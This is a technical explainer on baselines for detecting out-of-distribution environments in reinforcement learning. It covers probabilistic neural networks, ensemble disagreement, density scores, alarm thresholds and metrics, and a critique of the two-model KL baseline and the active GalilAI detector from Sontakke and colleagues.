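# Probabilistic neural network baselines for detecting out-of-distribution environments in reinforcement learning

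## What it means for a trained agent to meet an unfamiliar environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It usually learns in one environment, often a simulator, and then acts in another that is rarely identical. For example, a motor wears out, dust settles on a camera lens, or the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Behaviour that worked in training may then fail without any warning from the agent. Researchers call an environment out-of-distribution (OOD) when its dynamics, observations or actuation differ from those in the agent's training. OOD detection is the task of noticing this difference from the data the agent produces as it runs, early enough for a person or a simpler controller to take over.

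Most papers that propose a new detector compare it with simple methods, or baselines. The common ones are neural networks that predict a probability distribution over the next state, ensembles of such networks, and estimates of how densely the training data cover a given situation. How well each performs depends heavily on what has changed in the environment and on whether the agent's behaviour exposes the change.

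### States, transitions and environments

A robot with three fingers of three joints each can learn to lift blocks from a table. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) experimented with a simulated robot of this kind in *GalilAI*. At each time step the robot is in a state $s$, which might consist of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position and speed of the block. The agent sends an action $a$, a set of motor commands, and physics produces the next state $s'$. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that picks actions from states. Training adjusts the policy, which usually stays fixed after deployment.

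The standard formal description of this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple $(S, A, P, R)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward. The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

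An unusual state is one that the agent rarely or never visited in training. If somebody puts the block at the far edge of the table, the robot is in an unusual state even though the physics hasn't changed. Normal episodes also contain unusual states. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) includes tasks in which the robot moves quickly from its starting position to a stable one and stays there, so the data contains few states from the start of an episode.

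A transition $(s, a, s')$ is unusual if the next state $s'$ is unexpected given the state $s$ and action $a$. For example, the finger presses a block with the usual force, as it has many times before, but the block hardly moves. One such transition may be a chance slip of the kind that also happened occasionally in the training environment.

A changed environment is one in which $P$ itself is different. Individual transitions may be only weak evidence of this, because a good policy corrects small errors as they arise, and a robot with altered physics can therefore stay entirely within states it knows well. Haider and colleagues define OOD detection at the level of the environment, so the detector should accept samples from the training MDP and reject samples from a perturbed version of it. They expect an alarm when a perturbation is severe enough to hurt the policy's performance, but not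 when it is minor and the policy performs as before. This rule is practical, but it ties the definition to reward, and they acknowledge that an MDP could in theory change drastically while the reward stays the same.

### Sensory and semantic shift

Nasvytis and colleagues define a sensory anomaly as a perturbation that changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics, as when the robot's readings of the block's position become noisy. It can turn the MDP into a partially observable one, in which the agent can no longer determine the true state from its observations. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, as a heavier block or weaker gravity would. The distinction comes from supervised learning, where a shift may affect only the inputs or also their labels. RL data have no labels, so the definition uses the transition function instead.

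Actuator faults are semantic disturbances because they change the transition function from commands to next states. If a motor delivers half of every commanded movement, command $a$ now has the outcome that $a/2$ used to have. Haider and colleagues argue similarly when they count altered actions as semantic disturbances.

A detector that receives only observations cannot always tell the two kinds of shift apart. If the position sensor slips and from then on reports every block 2 cm too far to the left, the recorded block jumps sideways at the moment of the slip, which looks like a strange physical event. Afterwards the step-to-step changes look normal again, except that contact with the finger happens in slightly the wrong place. Sensory shift can produce unusual transitions without any unusual state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a fault that replaces each observation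 with one from several steps earlier, so each reading is an ordinary state and only its relation to the accompanying action is wrong.

### Passive and active detection

A passive detector scores whatever data the agent's ordinary policy produces. If the transition function has changed only for states and actions that the policy never reaches, the recorded trajectories have the same distribution as before, and a passive detector can do no better than chance, whatever score it uses. For example, a robot that lifts blocks with two fingers will produce no evidence about a broken motor in its third finger. Sontakke and colleagues start from this point to argue for active detection, in which the agent chooses actions to reveal a change.

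The second argument from Sontakke and colleagues is that a failure can be ambiguous. If a robot fails to lift a block, the block may be heavy, as some blocks in training were, or a motor may have failed, making a light block seem heavy. Moving the finger with nothing in its grip would help to separate these explanations, but training a policy to lift blocks gives it no incentive to do that. Only the motor failure would make the environment unfamiliar under their definition. They treat a new value of a property that varied in training, such as mass, as within the distribution, and a change in a property that training held constant, such as the health of the motor, as outside it.

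The test actions used in active detection take time and may be unwise on a damaged machine. *GalilAI* gives the example of a pilot who suspects an engine failure and yaws the aircraft from side to side to check. This test is reasonable for a pilot but may be too risky for a learning system to try in flight. The baselines below are usually passive.

### Networks that predict a distribution

To recognise an abnormal transition, a detector needs a model of normal ones. This transition model, learned from recorded triples $(s_n, a_n, s_{n+1})$, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The simplest version outputs a single prediction and minimises the squared error, but it doesn't estimate how large an error to expect. A detector needs that estimate because a 2 cm error is routine where the grip often slips but should cause concern where the block sits firmly on the table.

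A probabilistic neural network (PNN) addresses this by outputting the parameters of a probability distribution. In the version that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use for numerical predictions, the final layer produces a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input $x$, and training treats the observed value $y$ as a draw from the Gaussian with those parameters. The loss is the negative log-likelihood:

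$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

For a transition model, $x$ is the pair $(s, a)$ and $y$ is one coordinate of the next state. If the coordinates are independent, the total loss is the sum of their losses. Increasing $\sigma^2$ reduces the second term for a given error but increases the first. If the error at some input is $e$ and the network can adjust only the variance, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives $\sigma^2 = e^2$. Over many noisy examples of the same situation, the best variance is the average squared error, so a typical error of 0.2 gives a predicted variance of 0.04. To keep the variance positive, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the raw output through the function $\log(1+e^z)$ and add a tiny minimum such as $10^{-6}$.

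Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, brought such networks into RL for planning. Their networks predict the change from the current state to the next, and a planner uses these predictions to compare candidate action sequences. The paper distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as noise in the sensors or the motion, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the transition function due to limited data, and it should vanish as the amount of data approaches infinity. The variance output of a PNN captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

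The loss constrains the predicted variance only at the training points, so nothing ensures that the variance will be high in unfamiliar states. Chua and colleagues observed that on unseen states it sometimes fell to zero or grew towards infinity. They fixed this for planning by confining the variance between the lowest and highest values predicted on the training data. The fix makes the variance less useful for detection, because it can then never exceed the variance in the noisiest region of normal operation, and a high value no longer distinguishes an unfamiliar state from a familiar but noisy one.

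The term "probabilistic neural network" also has an older use. In *Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Specht (1990) used it for a four-layer classifier that estimates the density of each class with kernels and assigns an input to the most probable class. This classifier is different from a network that outputs a mean and a variance.

### Why an ensemble, and what its disagreement misses

To capture epistemic uncertainty, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks (five by default) on the same task and combine their predictions. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. The networks make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, because they all fit the same targets there, but their predictions tend to diverge far from the data, where no targets constrain them.

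Chua and colleagues show the effect on a toy dataset of 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle of the input range. Two networks fitted to these points agree near the data and tend to disagree away from them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. As they added networks, the predictions on the letters became more spread out over the digit classes, which is desirable because the letters belong to none of them.

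The recipes differ in the data used to train each network. Chua and colleagues, and later Haider and colleagues, give each of their five networks its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset. On average such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping gave worse results than training every network on the full dataset. It is less clear whether bootstrapping hurts a detector, because more varied networks may disagree more usefully even if each is a little less accurate.

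With $M$ networks, the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad \mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m.$$

The epistemic part is the ensemble disagreement. Mittag and colleagues sum it over the coordinates of the state and use this sum alone as an anomaly score.

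A small example shows what this score can and cannot detect. Two networks predict the height of the block after a lift. One predicts a mean of 1.0 and the other 1.2, each with variance 0.04, so the combined mean is 1.1. The aleatoric part is 0.04, and the epistemic part, which measures the networks' disagreement, is $(0.1^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.01$. If the block arrives at 1.1, the squared error from the ensemble mean is 0. If it arrives at 2.0, the squared error is 0.81, an error of about four standard deviations given the total variance of 0.05. The disagreement is 0.01 in both cases because its formula does not include the observed next state.

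Disagreement therefore does not detect changed dynamics at familiar states and actions. It measures whether the ensemble has had enough data about a state and action, and a change in physics can make the predictions wrong without affecting how much data the ensemble has had. Disagreement can also cause a false alarm. If the block starts at the edge of the table, the two networks might predict 0.5 and 1.7. The disagreement jumps to 0.36 and may set off an alarm, even though the physics is unchanged and the block might land exactly where one of the networks predicted.

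Disagreement can still detect semantic shift, though with a delay. A block that flies up to 2.0 may put the robot into a state it has never visited, and the networks receive that state as input at the next step. Disagreement can then rise, one or more steps late, unless the policy first returns the robot to familiar states. A prediction-error score, such as the one used by Haider and colleagues' detector PEDM, compares the prediction with the observed outcome, so it doesn't require the robot to reach an unfamiliar state. Sontakke and colleagues use the same kind of network differently in their 2021 baseline, which compares a model of the training environment with a model of the test environment.

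### Density scores

One can also do without prediction and ask how common a situation was in the training data. A density score is high where the estimated density of those data is low. The simplest treats the data as one elliptical cloud. With training mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis score, as Mittag and colleagues define it, is

$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu),$$

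the squared distance from the mean after rescaling by the covariance. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inversion stable. The covariance matters because robot data tend to be strongly correlated. Suppose two joint angles have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, since the fingers usually close together. A reading of $(1, 1)$ then scores about 1.05, with $\lambda$ set to zero, while $(1, -1)$ scores 20. Each angle taken singly is equally ordinary in both readings, and only the combination is odd.

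A single ellipse describes some data badly. If the robot spends its time either reaching for blocks or holding them, the data form two clusters, and the mean may lie in the empty space between them. A state in that gap would get a score near zero. Kernel density estimation avoids the problem by placing a small bump $K_h$, of width $h$ and total volume 1, on every one of the $n$ training points. The estimated density at $x$ is the average height of the bumps there:

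$$z_t = -\log\big(\epsilon + \hat p(x_t)\big), \qquad \hat p(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \le n}\, K_h(x - x_j).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A very small width makes almost every new point look strange, while a very large one blurs the clusters together. The method also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

The choice of $x$ determines what either score can detect. If $x$ is the state alone, neither score can detect a changed transition between two ordinary states. If $x$ is the triple $(s, a, s')$, the unusual combination can in principle stand out, as $(1, -1)$ did, but the density estimate must then cover more than twice as many dimensions with the same amount of data.

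### From a score to a verdict

All these methods produce a score at every time step, and a higher score is more suspicious. Raising an alarm requires a threshold. Nobody has data from the unknown fault in advance, so the threshold normally comes from clean runs, for instance a high percentile of the clean scores or the largest clean score. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags 1% of normal steps, which means five false alarms on average in a 500-step episode. It therefore matters a lot whether a stated false-alarm rate refers to steps or to episodes.

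Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of anomalous cases flagged, against the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of normal cases flagged, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. For example, if two anomalous cases score 0.8 and 0.3 and two normal cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the anomalous case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector systematically scores normal cases higher than anomalous ones.

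Haider and colleagues compared two scores computed from the same ensemble on four simulated control tasks. The score based on prediction error reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.96, while the score based only on the variance of the ensemble's predictions reached between 0.48 and 0.74. That variance included the aleatoric part, so the test does not perfectly isolate disagreement between the networks. Haider and colleagues conjecture that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions on anomalous states, which is the failure one would expect from the arithmetic in the two-network example.

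Nasvytis and colleagues point out that AUROC gives no rule for deciding when to raise an alarm. It also ignores how rare anomalies are. Suppose that 1 step in 100 is anomalous and that a threshold catches 95% of anomalous steps while flagging 5% of normal ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only about 16%. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, reflects this rarity because the curve plots precision against recall, the share of anomalies caught. Its chance level equals the proportion of anomalous cases in the test, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing in a balanced test but would be impressive where anomalies are 1% of the data.

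FPR at 95% TPR is the share of normal cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so lower is better. Setting that threshold requires scores from anomalous cases. The metric therefore describes how much the normal and anomalous scores overlap, and an operator with only normal data could not count on achieving the reported rate.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm. It is perhaps the measure operators care about most, but it depends on how missed detections are counted. When a detector never fires, Nasvytis and colleagues enter the maximum episode length, while Mittag and colleagues record the alarm at the last step of the trajectory. Under the first convention, with episodes of 200 steps, a detector that fires immediately in half the episodes and never in the other half has an average delay of 100 steps,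 the same as one that always fires 100 steps late. A detector that fires at every step has a delay of zero, so a delay means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

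## A baseline that compares two learned models of the environment

Some detectors classify the environment as a whole instead of scoring each time step. Sontakke and colleagues proposed one in 2021 as a simple baseline to compare with GalilAI, their agent that experiments on its environment. The baseline trains a transition model in each of the two environments being compared and measures how much the models' predictions differ.

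The second model learns from what happens in the test environment, so comparing the two models can reveal changed physics in familiar states, which disagreement within a single ensemble cannot. If a push that used to slide a block 1.0 units now slides it 1.2, the two models will come to predict different distances.

### From two datasets to one number

The procedure has four steps.

1. Record transitions $(s, a, s')$ in the training environment and fit an ensemble of PNNs to them by minimising the negative log-likelihood.
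2. Record transitions in the test environment and fit a second ensemble in the same way.
3. Give both ensembles the same states and actions, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions.
4. Flag the test environment if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

The KL divergence is the average of $\log (p'/p)$ over outcomes drawn from $p'$, where $p'$ is the test model's prediction and $p$ the training model's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For Gaussian predictions over $d$ state coordinates, with mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$ from the test model and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the training model, it equals

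$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\left[\log\frac{|\Sigma|}{|\Sigma'|} - d + (\mu'-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu'-\mu) + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'\big)\right].$$

This is the standard form. Equation 10 in the preprint has an error in the quadratic term, where the first factor subtracts the test mean from itself, so the printed formula would ignore any difference between the predicted means. This is probably a typo, since the second factor is correct.

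In one dimension the formula becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\left[\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2} - 1 + \frac{(\mu'-\mu)^2 + \sigma'^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Suppose the test model predicts that the block slides 1.2, the training model predicts 1.0, and both give a variance of 0.04. The divergence is $0.2^2/(2 \times 0.04) = 0.5$. If the means are equal but the test variance is 0.08 and the training variance is 0.04, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\log 0.5 - 1 + 2)$, or about 0.15. Swapping the two variances gives about 0.10, so the order of the models matters.

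The training variance is in the denominator, so the score measures a change relative to the usual noise. A shift of 0.02 in a coordinate with variance 0.0001 gives a divergence of 2, four times the score for the block that slid 0.2 too far. Such a small shift may not affect the task, but a high score may still be right under the definition in *GalilAI*, which doesn't depend on performance. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), like Haider and colleagues, instead calls for a detector that is insensitive to changes that don't harm the robot's performance.

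The preprint omits two details of the third step. The first is how to turn an ensemble into the single Gaussian that the formula requires. The obvious choice is the combined mean and variance that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use. The second is which state-action pairs to average the divergence over. If the pairs come from the test recording, the training model may have to predict for states that were not in its data. If they come from the training recording, the test model has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because it is usually fitted to less data.

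### Changes that the detector should ignore

GalilAI's agents train in several environments. If the block's mass varies between them, the detector should accept a block with a different mass. But the baseline's formula compares the test environment with only one training environment and does not distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

Suppose that in training, light blocks slide 1.2 on average and heavy blocks 0.8, each with variance 0.04. A training model trained only on heavy blocks gives a divergence of 2 when the robot pushes an ordinary light one. Pooling the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the state doesn't include the mass, a model trained on equal numbers of light and heavy blocks can at best predict the mixture, with mean 1.0 and variance 0.08. The ordinary light block now gives a divergence of about 0.35. A light block pushed by a weakened motor slides 1.0,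 which matches the average over the training blocks, so the divergence is only about 0.10, lower than when the motor works normally.

One could instead train a separate model for each training environment and take the lowest divergence. The ordinary light block would then score 0, and the block pushed by the weak motor would score 0.5. However, a healthy robot pushing a block of medium mass might also produce a slide of 1.0, which would score 0.5 too. No threshold can separate these two cases if the recording contains only slides of this kind.

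### A threshold at the mean

Sontakke and colleagues train both models over multiple random seeds and use the mean divergence of "the first k seeds" as the threshold. They don't say clearly which environments those seeds come from, so the meaning of the threshold is unclear.

Their notation uses the same symbol for the test environment in the threshold and in the verdict. If the seeds do come from the environment under test, the threshold rises with the score. A severe fault with divergences around 0.5 would have a threshold around 0.5, and a clean environment with divergences around 0.1 would have one around 0.1. With or without a fault, roughly half of the remaining seeds would exceed the threshold. They probably did not intend this.

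A more sensible reading is that the seeds come from in-distribution runs, where any divergence is due to training noise and limited data. But the mean is still a poor threshold because it is in the middle of the clean scores. If those scores are distributed roughly symmetrically, the detector flags about half of all clean runs. KL divergences can't be negative and often have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median and lowers this share somewhat. For an exponential distribution it would be 37%, still far too high for an alarm.

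Setting the threshold at a high quantile of the clean scores would control the false alarm rate directly. The table shows the effect for invented scores that follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean score is 0.10 for clean runs, 0.15 for runs with a mild fault and 0.20 for runs with a larger fault.

| Threshold | Clean runs flagged | Mild fault flagged | Larger fault flagged |
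|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of clean scores (0.100) | 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95th percentile (0.133) | 5% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 99th percentile (0.147) | 1% | 57% | nearly 100% |

The threshold at the mean detects nearly every mild fault, but it also raises a false alarm in half of the clean runs. *GalilAI* reports its results as the number of detections in 10 runs with different seeds. If the runs were independent, a detector with this false alarm rate would raise no false alarms in ten clean runs about 0.1% of the time. A detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile would do so about 60% of the time.

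The mean can also be too high. If four clean seeds give 0.10 and a fifth trains badly and gives 1.0, the mean is 0.28, and the detector misses both faults in the table. The same happens if the seeds come from a mixture of clean and faulty environments. With one clean run at 0.10, one mild fault at 0.15 and one severe fault at 1.0, the threshold would be about 0.42, which flags the severe fault but misses the mild one. Using such a mixture also requires examples of faults in advance.

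Estimating a quantile takes more clean runs than estimating a mean. If the threshold is the largest of $n$ clean scores, a new clean run from the same source exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$ on average. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 clean runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99. Each clean run in this baseline involves recording a new dataset and training another ensemble, so with five networks per ensemble, the 5% rate requires training 95 networks.

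Work on other kinds of drift has used simpler rules. *RDumb++* (2026) monitors an image classifier under changing conditions, such as fog followed by frost. It computes the KL divergence between the classifier's current class probabilities and a reference, and declares drift when the divergence is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its running mean. With the clean scores in the table, three standard deviations would put the upper limit at 0.16. This rule needs only estimates of the mean and spread, but its false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution.

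*S-TRIGGER* (2019) instead applies Welch's t-test to two samples of errors from a network that compresses and reconstructs observations, to check whether their means are equal. It argues that a raw threshold depends on an arbitrary scale that changes with the environments, whereas a significance level does not. Applied to the two-model baseline, the test could compare ten clean divergences with ten from the test environment. For the mild fault in the table, the difference of 0.05 would be about 5.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference only if each divergence comes from a fresh recording. Retraining ten times on one recording measures variation between seeds but reveals little about variation between recordings, so an unusual but clean recording could look like a changed environment.

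### What the second model costs

If the test model has too little data, its errors look like a change in the physics. Suppose it only has to estimate the mean outcome of one action in one state, from $n$ observations, and that the training model is exact. The expected squared error of the estimated mean is $\sigma^2/n$, which adds $1/(2n)$ to the expected divergence for each coordinate. With 20 coordinates and 10 observations, a normal environment gets an expected score of 1.0, twice the score of the block that slid too far. With 1,000 observations, the expected score is 0.01. A real transition model needs far more data because it has to learn about many states and actions.

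The threshold therefore has to come from clean models trained on the same amount of data as the test model. If the clean runs were long and the test run is short, the detector will tend to flag the test environment merely because its run was short.

Random seeds also add error. Suppose the mean predicted by a single network varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the predicted variance is 0.04. Two such networks, trained on the same environment, have an expected divergence of 0.25. Averaging an ensemble of five networks on each side reduces this to about 0.05, but doesn't remove errors that all five members share because they learned from the same small recording.

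A few bad predictions can also dominate the average, because a network's predicted variance can fall close to zero in unseen states. If the training model gives a variance of 0.0001 at some input, and the test model gives the same variance but a mean 0.2 away, the divergence is 200. One such input in a thousand adds 0.2 to the average score, which is more than the gap between the clean runs and either fault in the table. Setting a lower limit on the variance or using the median over inputs would make the score more stable, but the median would hide a fault that affects only a few states.

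The score also comes late, because the agent must first record transitions in the changed environment and a new ensemble must finish training on them. If the fault begins partway through the recording, the normal data dilute it. For example, if the block slides 1.0 in the first 80% of the recording and 1.2 in the rest, the test model fits a mean of 1.04 and a variance of about 0.046. The divergence falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, and it doesn't show when the change happened. Repeating the procedure on short windows would locate the change better, but each window would have less data.

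Detectors with only one model avoid this delay. The baselines in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) compare a model's predictions of future observations with the actual ones. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) makes the same comparison during deployment, using the model the agent already learned in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) uses a single PNN of the training dynamics to check the new state at every time step, and accepts it only if the transition to it was likely enough under those dynamics.

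An advantage of the second model is that it can distinguish a shifted outcome from a noisier one. Suppose the training model has mean 1.0 and variance 0.04, and each observed error is measured as $e^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The average error is 0.5 in normal operation. It rises to 1.0 if the block slides 1.2 on average, and also if the mean stays the same and the variance doubles. The two-model divergence is 0.5 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and the second model's mean and variance show directly which of them changed. This would be useful for diagnosing a fault after an alarm. It is less clear that the extra model is worth adding to raise the alarm, since the average error increases in both cases.

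The preprint's description of the baseline omits how many seeds set the threshold, how many networks are in each ensemble, how large they are, how much data was collected from each environment and which policy collected it. The project page from Sontakke and colleagues shows GalilAI's learned behaviours but none of the baseline's settings. The project's public Python repository on GitHub would be the first place to look for them. The settings matter because a low detection rate or a high false-alarm rate could come from the two-model idea itself, a short test recording or a threshold set at the mean.

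## The 2021 comparison with an agent that experiments on its environment

Sontakke and colleagues built the two-model baseline to compare with GalilAI, an agent that picks actions to find out what has changed. GalilAI detects a change by repeating the same short action sequence in several environments and comparing the resulting trajectories directly, which requires no transition model. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, they write that GalilAI "outperforms the baseline significantly". This may well be true in their experiments, but the two methods differ in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about probabilistic networks in general.

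### Heavy blocks and broken motors

GalilAI describes an environment by its causal factors, which are physical properties such as mass, friction or gravity. A property counts as a causal factor if some action sequence reveals its value. When the agent carries out that sequence in environments with different values, the property must cause the trajectories to fall into separate groups at least a distance $\epsilon$ apart. Mass qualifies because lifting with a fixed force raises light blocks and leaves heavy ones on the table.

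The choice of action matters because each transition depends on only some of the factors. Friction with the table affects how far a block slides, but not whether a firm grip can lift it. A robot that only pushes blocks can't tell a heavy block from a rough table, while one that lifts them can measure mass separately.

Sontakke and colleagues call an environment with a heavy block in-task because block mass varied in training. They call one with a broken motor out-of-task (OOTD, for out-of-task distribution) because the motors always worked in training. Their definition doesn't limit how far a varied factor can move from its training values. If the training blocks weighed 0.1 to 0.5 kg, a 5 kg block would still be in-task, but under Haider and colleagues' definition, which depends on performance, a detector should raise an alarm.

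### The search for a revealing action

GalilAI first finds training environments that resemble the new one. It requires an agent that has already learned a belief function, which turns experience in an environment into a short numerical description of the factors that vary across training environments. The belief set consists of all training environments whose descriptions lie within a chosen distance of the new environment's description. If the robot fails to lift a block, the belief set contains the training environments with heavy blocks, whether the block is heavy or a motor has failed.

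The agent then searches for an action sequence that splits the belief set and the test environment into two groups. The search maximises a reward called causal curiosity, which Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Curiosity*, introduced to make agents discover experiments without supervision. For an action sequence $a_{0:T}$ and clusters of trajectories $C_1$ and $C_2$, the reward is

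$$J(a_{0:T}) = \min_{o \in C_1,\; o' \in C_2} d(o,o') \;-\; \max_{o,\,o'' \in C_1} d(o,o'') \;-\; \max_{o',\,o''' \in C_2} d(o',o''').$$

The first term is the gap between the clusters and the other two are their widths, so the reward is high when the clusters are tight and far apart. The reasoning is that a trajectory affected by many factors is complicated, so the outcomes would scatter and two clusters would describe them badly. Actions with a high reward should therefore isolate a single factor, much as a scientist varies one thing at a time.

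GalilAI flags the test environment if it is alone in its cluster. The table applies this rule to invented numbers. The belief set contains blocks of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 kg, and the agent considers two actions. One is a weak lift that raises only the 0.40 kg block, by 3 cm. The other moves an empty finger, which travels 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 cm in the three training environments.

| Test environment | Reward for the lift | Reward for the empty finger | Cluster containing the test environment | Verdict |
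|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 kg block, healthy motor | 3.0 | 0 | shared with two heavy blocks | in-task |
| 0.22 kg block, motor at 50% | 3.0 | 4.7 | alone | out-of-task |
| 0.40 kg block, motor at 90% | 3.0 | 0.7 | shared with two heavy blocks | in-task (wrong) |

In the second row, the finger travels 5.0 cm. The gap to the nearest healthy robot is 4.9 cm, and subtracting the 0.2 cm width of the healthy cluster gives 4.7 cm. In the third row, the finger travels 9.0 cm, so the gap is only 0.9 cm. The lift has the higher reward, and it separates the blocks by mass, which the detector should ignore. So a mild fault can go unnoticed because permitted variation within the belief set makes a larger difference.

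A narrower belief set would reduce this competition, but if it contains only one training environment, any split into two clusters puts the test environment in its own cluster, and GalilAI always raises an alarm. GalilAI also raises an alarm if the new block is slightly lighter than every block in the belief set and the agent finds a force that lifts only the new block. Sontakke and colleagues expect the clusters to be poorly separated for in-task environments, but their verdict rule doesn't require a minimum gap between them.

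It is harder to have enough similar environments when there are more factors. *Causal Curiosity* classifies each factor as high or low, which divides the training environments into two groups after the first factor, four after the second and so on. Its largest set had 60 environments and three factors (shape, size and mass), giving eight groups with an average of 7.5 environments each. With five factors, the average would fall to about two. *Causal Curiosity* acknowledges that the resources its method needs grow exponentially.

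The search also needs many trials. In *Causal Curiosity*, the planner draws 30 sequences of six control signals, runs each in every training environment and keeps the best 10% to guide the next draw. After 10 rounds, it has run 300 sequences in each environment, with a reset after every run. With the same settings, GalilAI would run 300 trials on the robot with the broken motor and return to every environment in the belief set to repeat them. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone would have to put the block back after each trial.

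### Results on two simulators

The experiments simulated the three-fingered robot in CausalWorld and three walking or running robots, called Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah, in the physics engine MuJoCo. In each experiment, Sontakke and colleagues varied one factor in training and changed a different one in the test. They ran GalilAI with 10 random seeds for every combination of the two factors' values.

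| Simulator | Varied in training | Changed in the test | GalilAI's detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | block mass | perception frequency | perfect |
| CausalWorld | block mass or size | motor damping | good for larger changes |
| CausalWorld | block size | block mass | good for larger changes |
| MuJoCo | robot mass | wind | relatively easy, best on Half-Cheetah |
| MuJoCo | robot mass | gravity | weak near the normal 9.8 |
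| MuJoCo | friction | robot mass | good for large changes, poor at 0.8 and 1.2 times the default on Half-Cheetah and Hopper |

Perception frequency is the frame rate of the robot's sensors. The CausalWorld experiments produced no false positives. According to the figure captions, the number in each cell counts correctly classified environments, but according to the text, it counts out-of-task verdicts. The text must be right, because the caption of the CausalWorld figure gives 0 as the ideal for the column where nothing has changed.

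Several of the learned experiments make physical sense. The agents learned to detect a change in gravity by letting themselves fall, which works because a falling body's acceleration doesn't depend on its mass. To detect a change in the robot's mass, they learned handstands, which Sontakke and colleagues say minimise horizontal friction. In wind, they used their bodies as sails. The weak results near normal gravity are also understandable, because a body falls 44 cm in 0.3 seconds under normal gravity and 46 cm if gravity is 5% stronger, and small variations in posture might hide that difference. There was no wind in training, so a robot carried along by wind is moving in a way that never occurred in training.

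Ten detections in 10 runs still leave the true detection rate uncertain. If that rate is $p$, the chance of 10 out of 10 is $p^{10}$, which falls to 2.5% at $p = 0.69$. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 69% to 100%. By the same calculation, a cell with no false alarms in 10 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 31%. Pooling five masses, each with 10 clean runs and no alarms, would lower this limit to about 7% if all 50 runs were independent.

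The same caution applies to comparisons between methods in one cell. If GalilAI detected a fault in 10 of 10 runs and the baseline in 7 of 10, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.21. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the baseline detected the fault in five or fewer runs. A consistent pattern across many cells would be stronger evidence, but less so the more those cells share the same trained agents.

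A detector's average performance over a grid also depends on the range of values in the grid. GalilAI would look much better on a grid with gravity from 2 to 20 than on one with gravity from 9 to 11. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies passive detection, warns that choosing the severity of faults after seeing the detectors' results would introduce selection bias.

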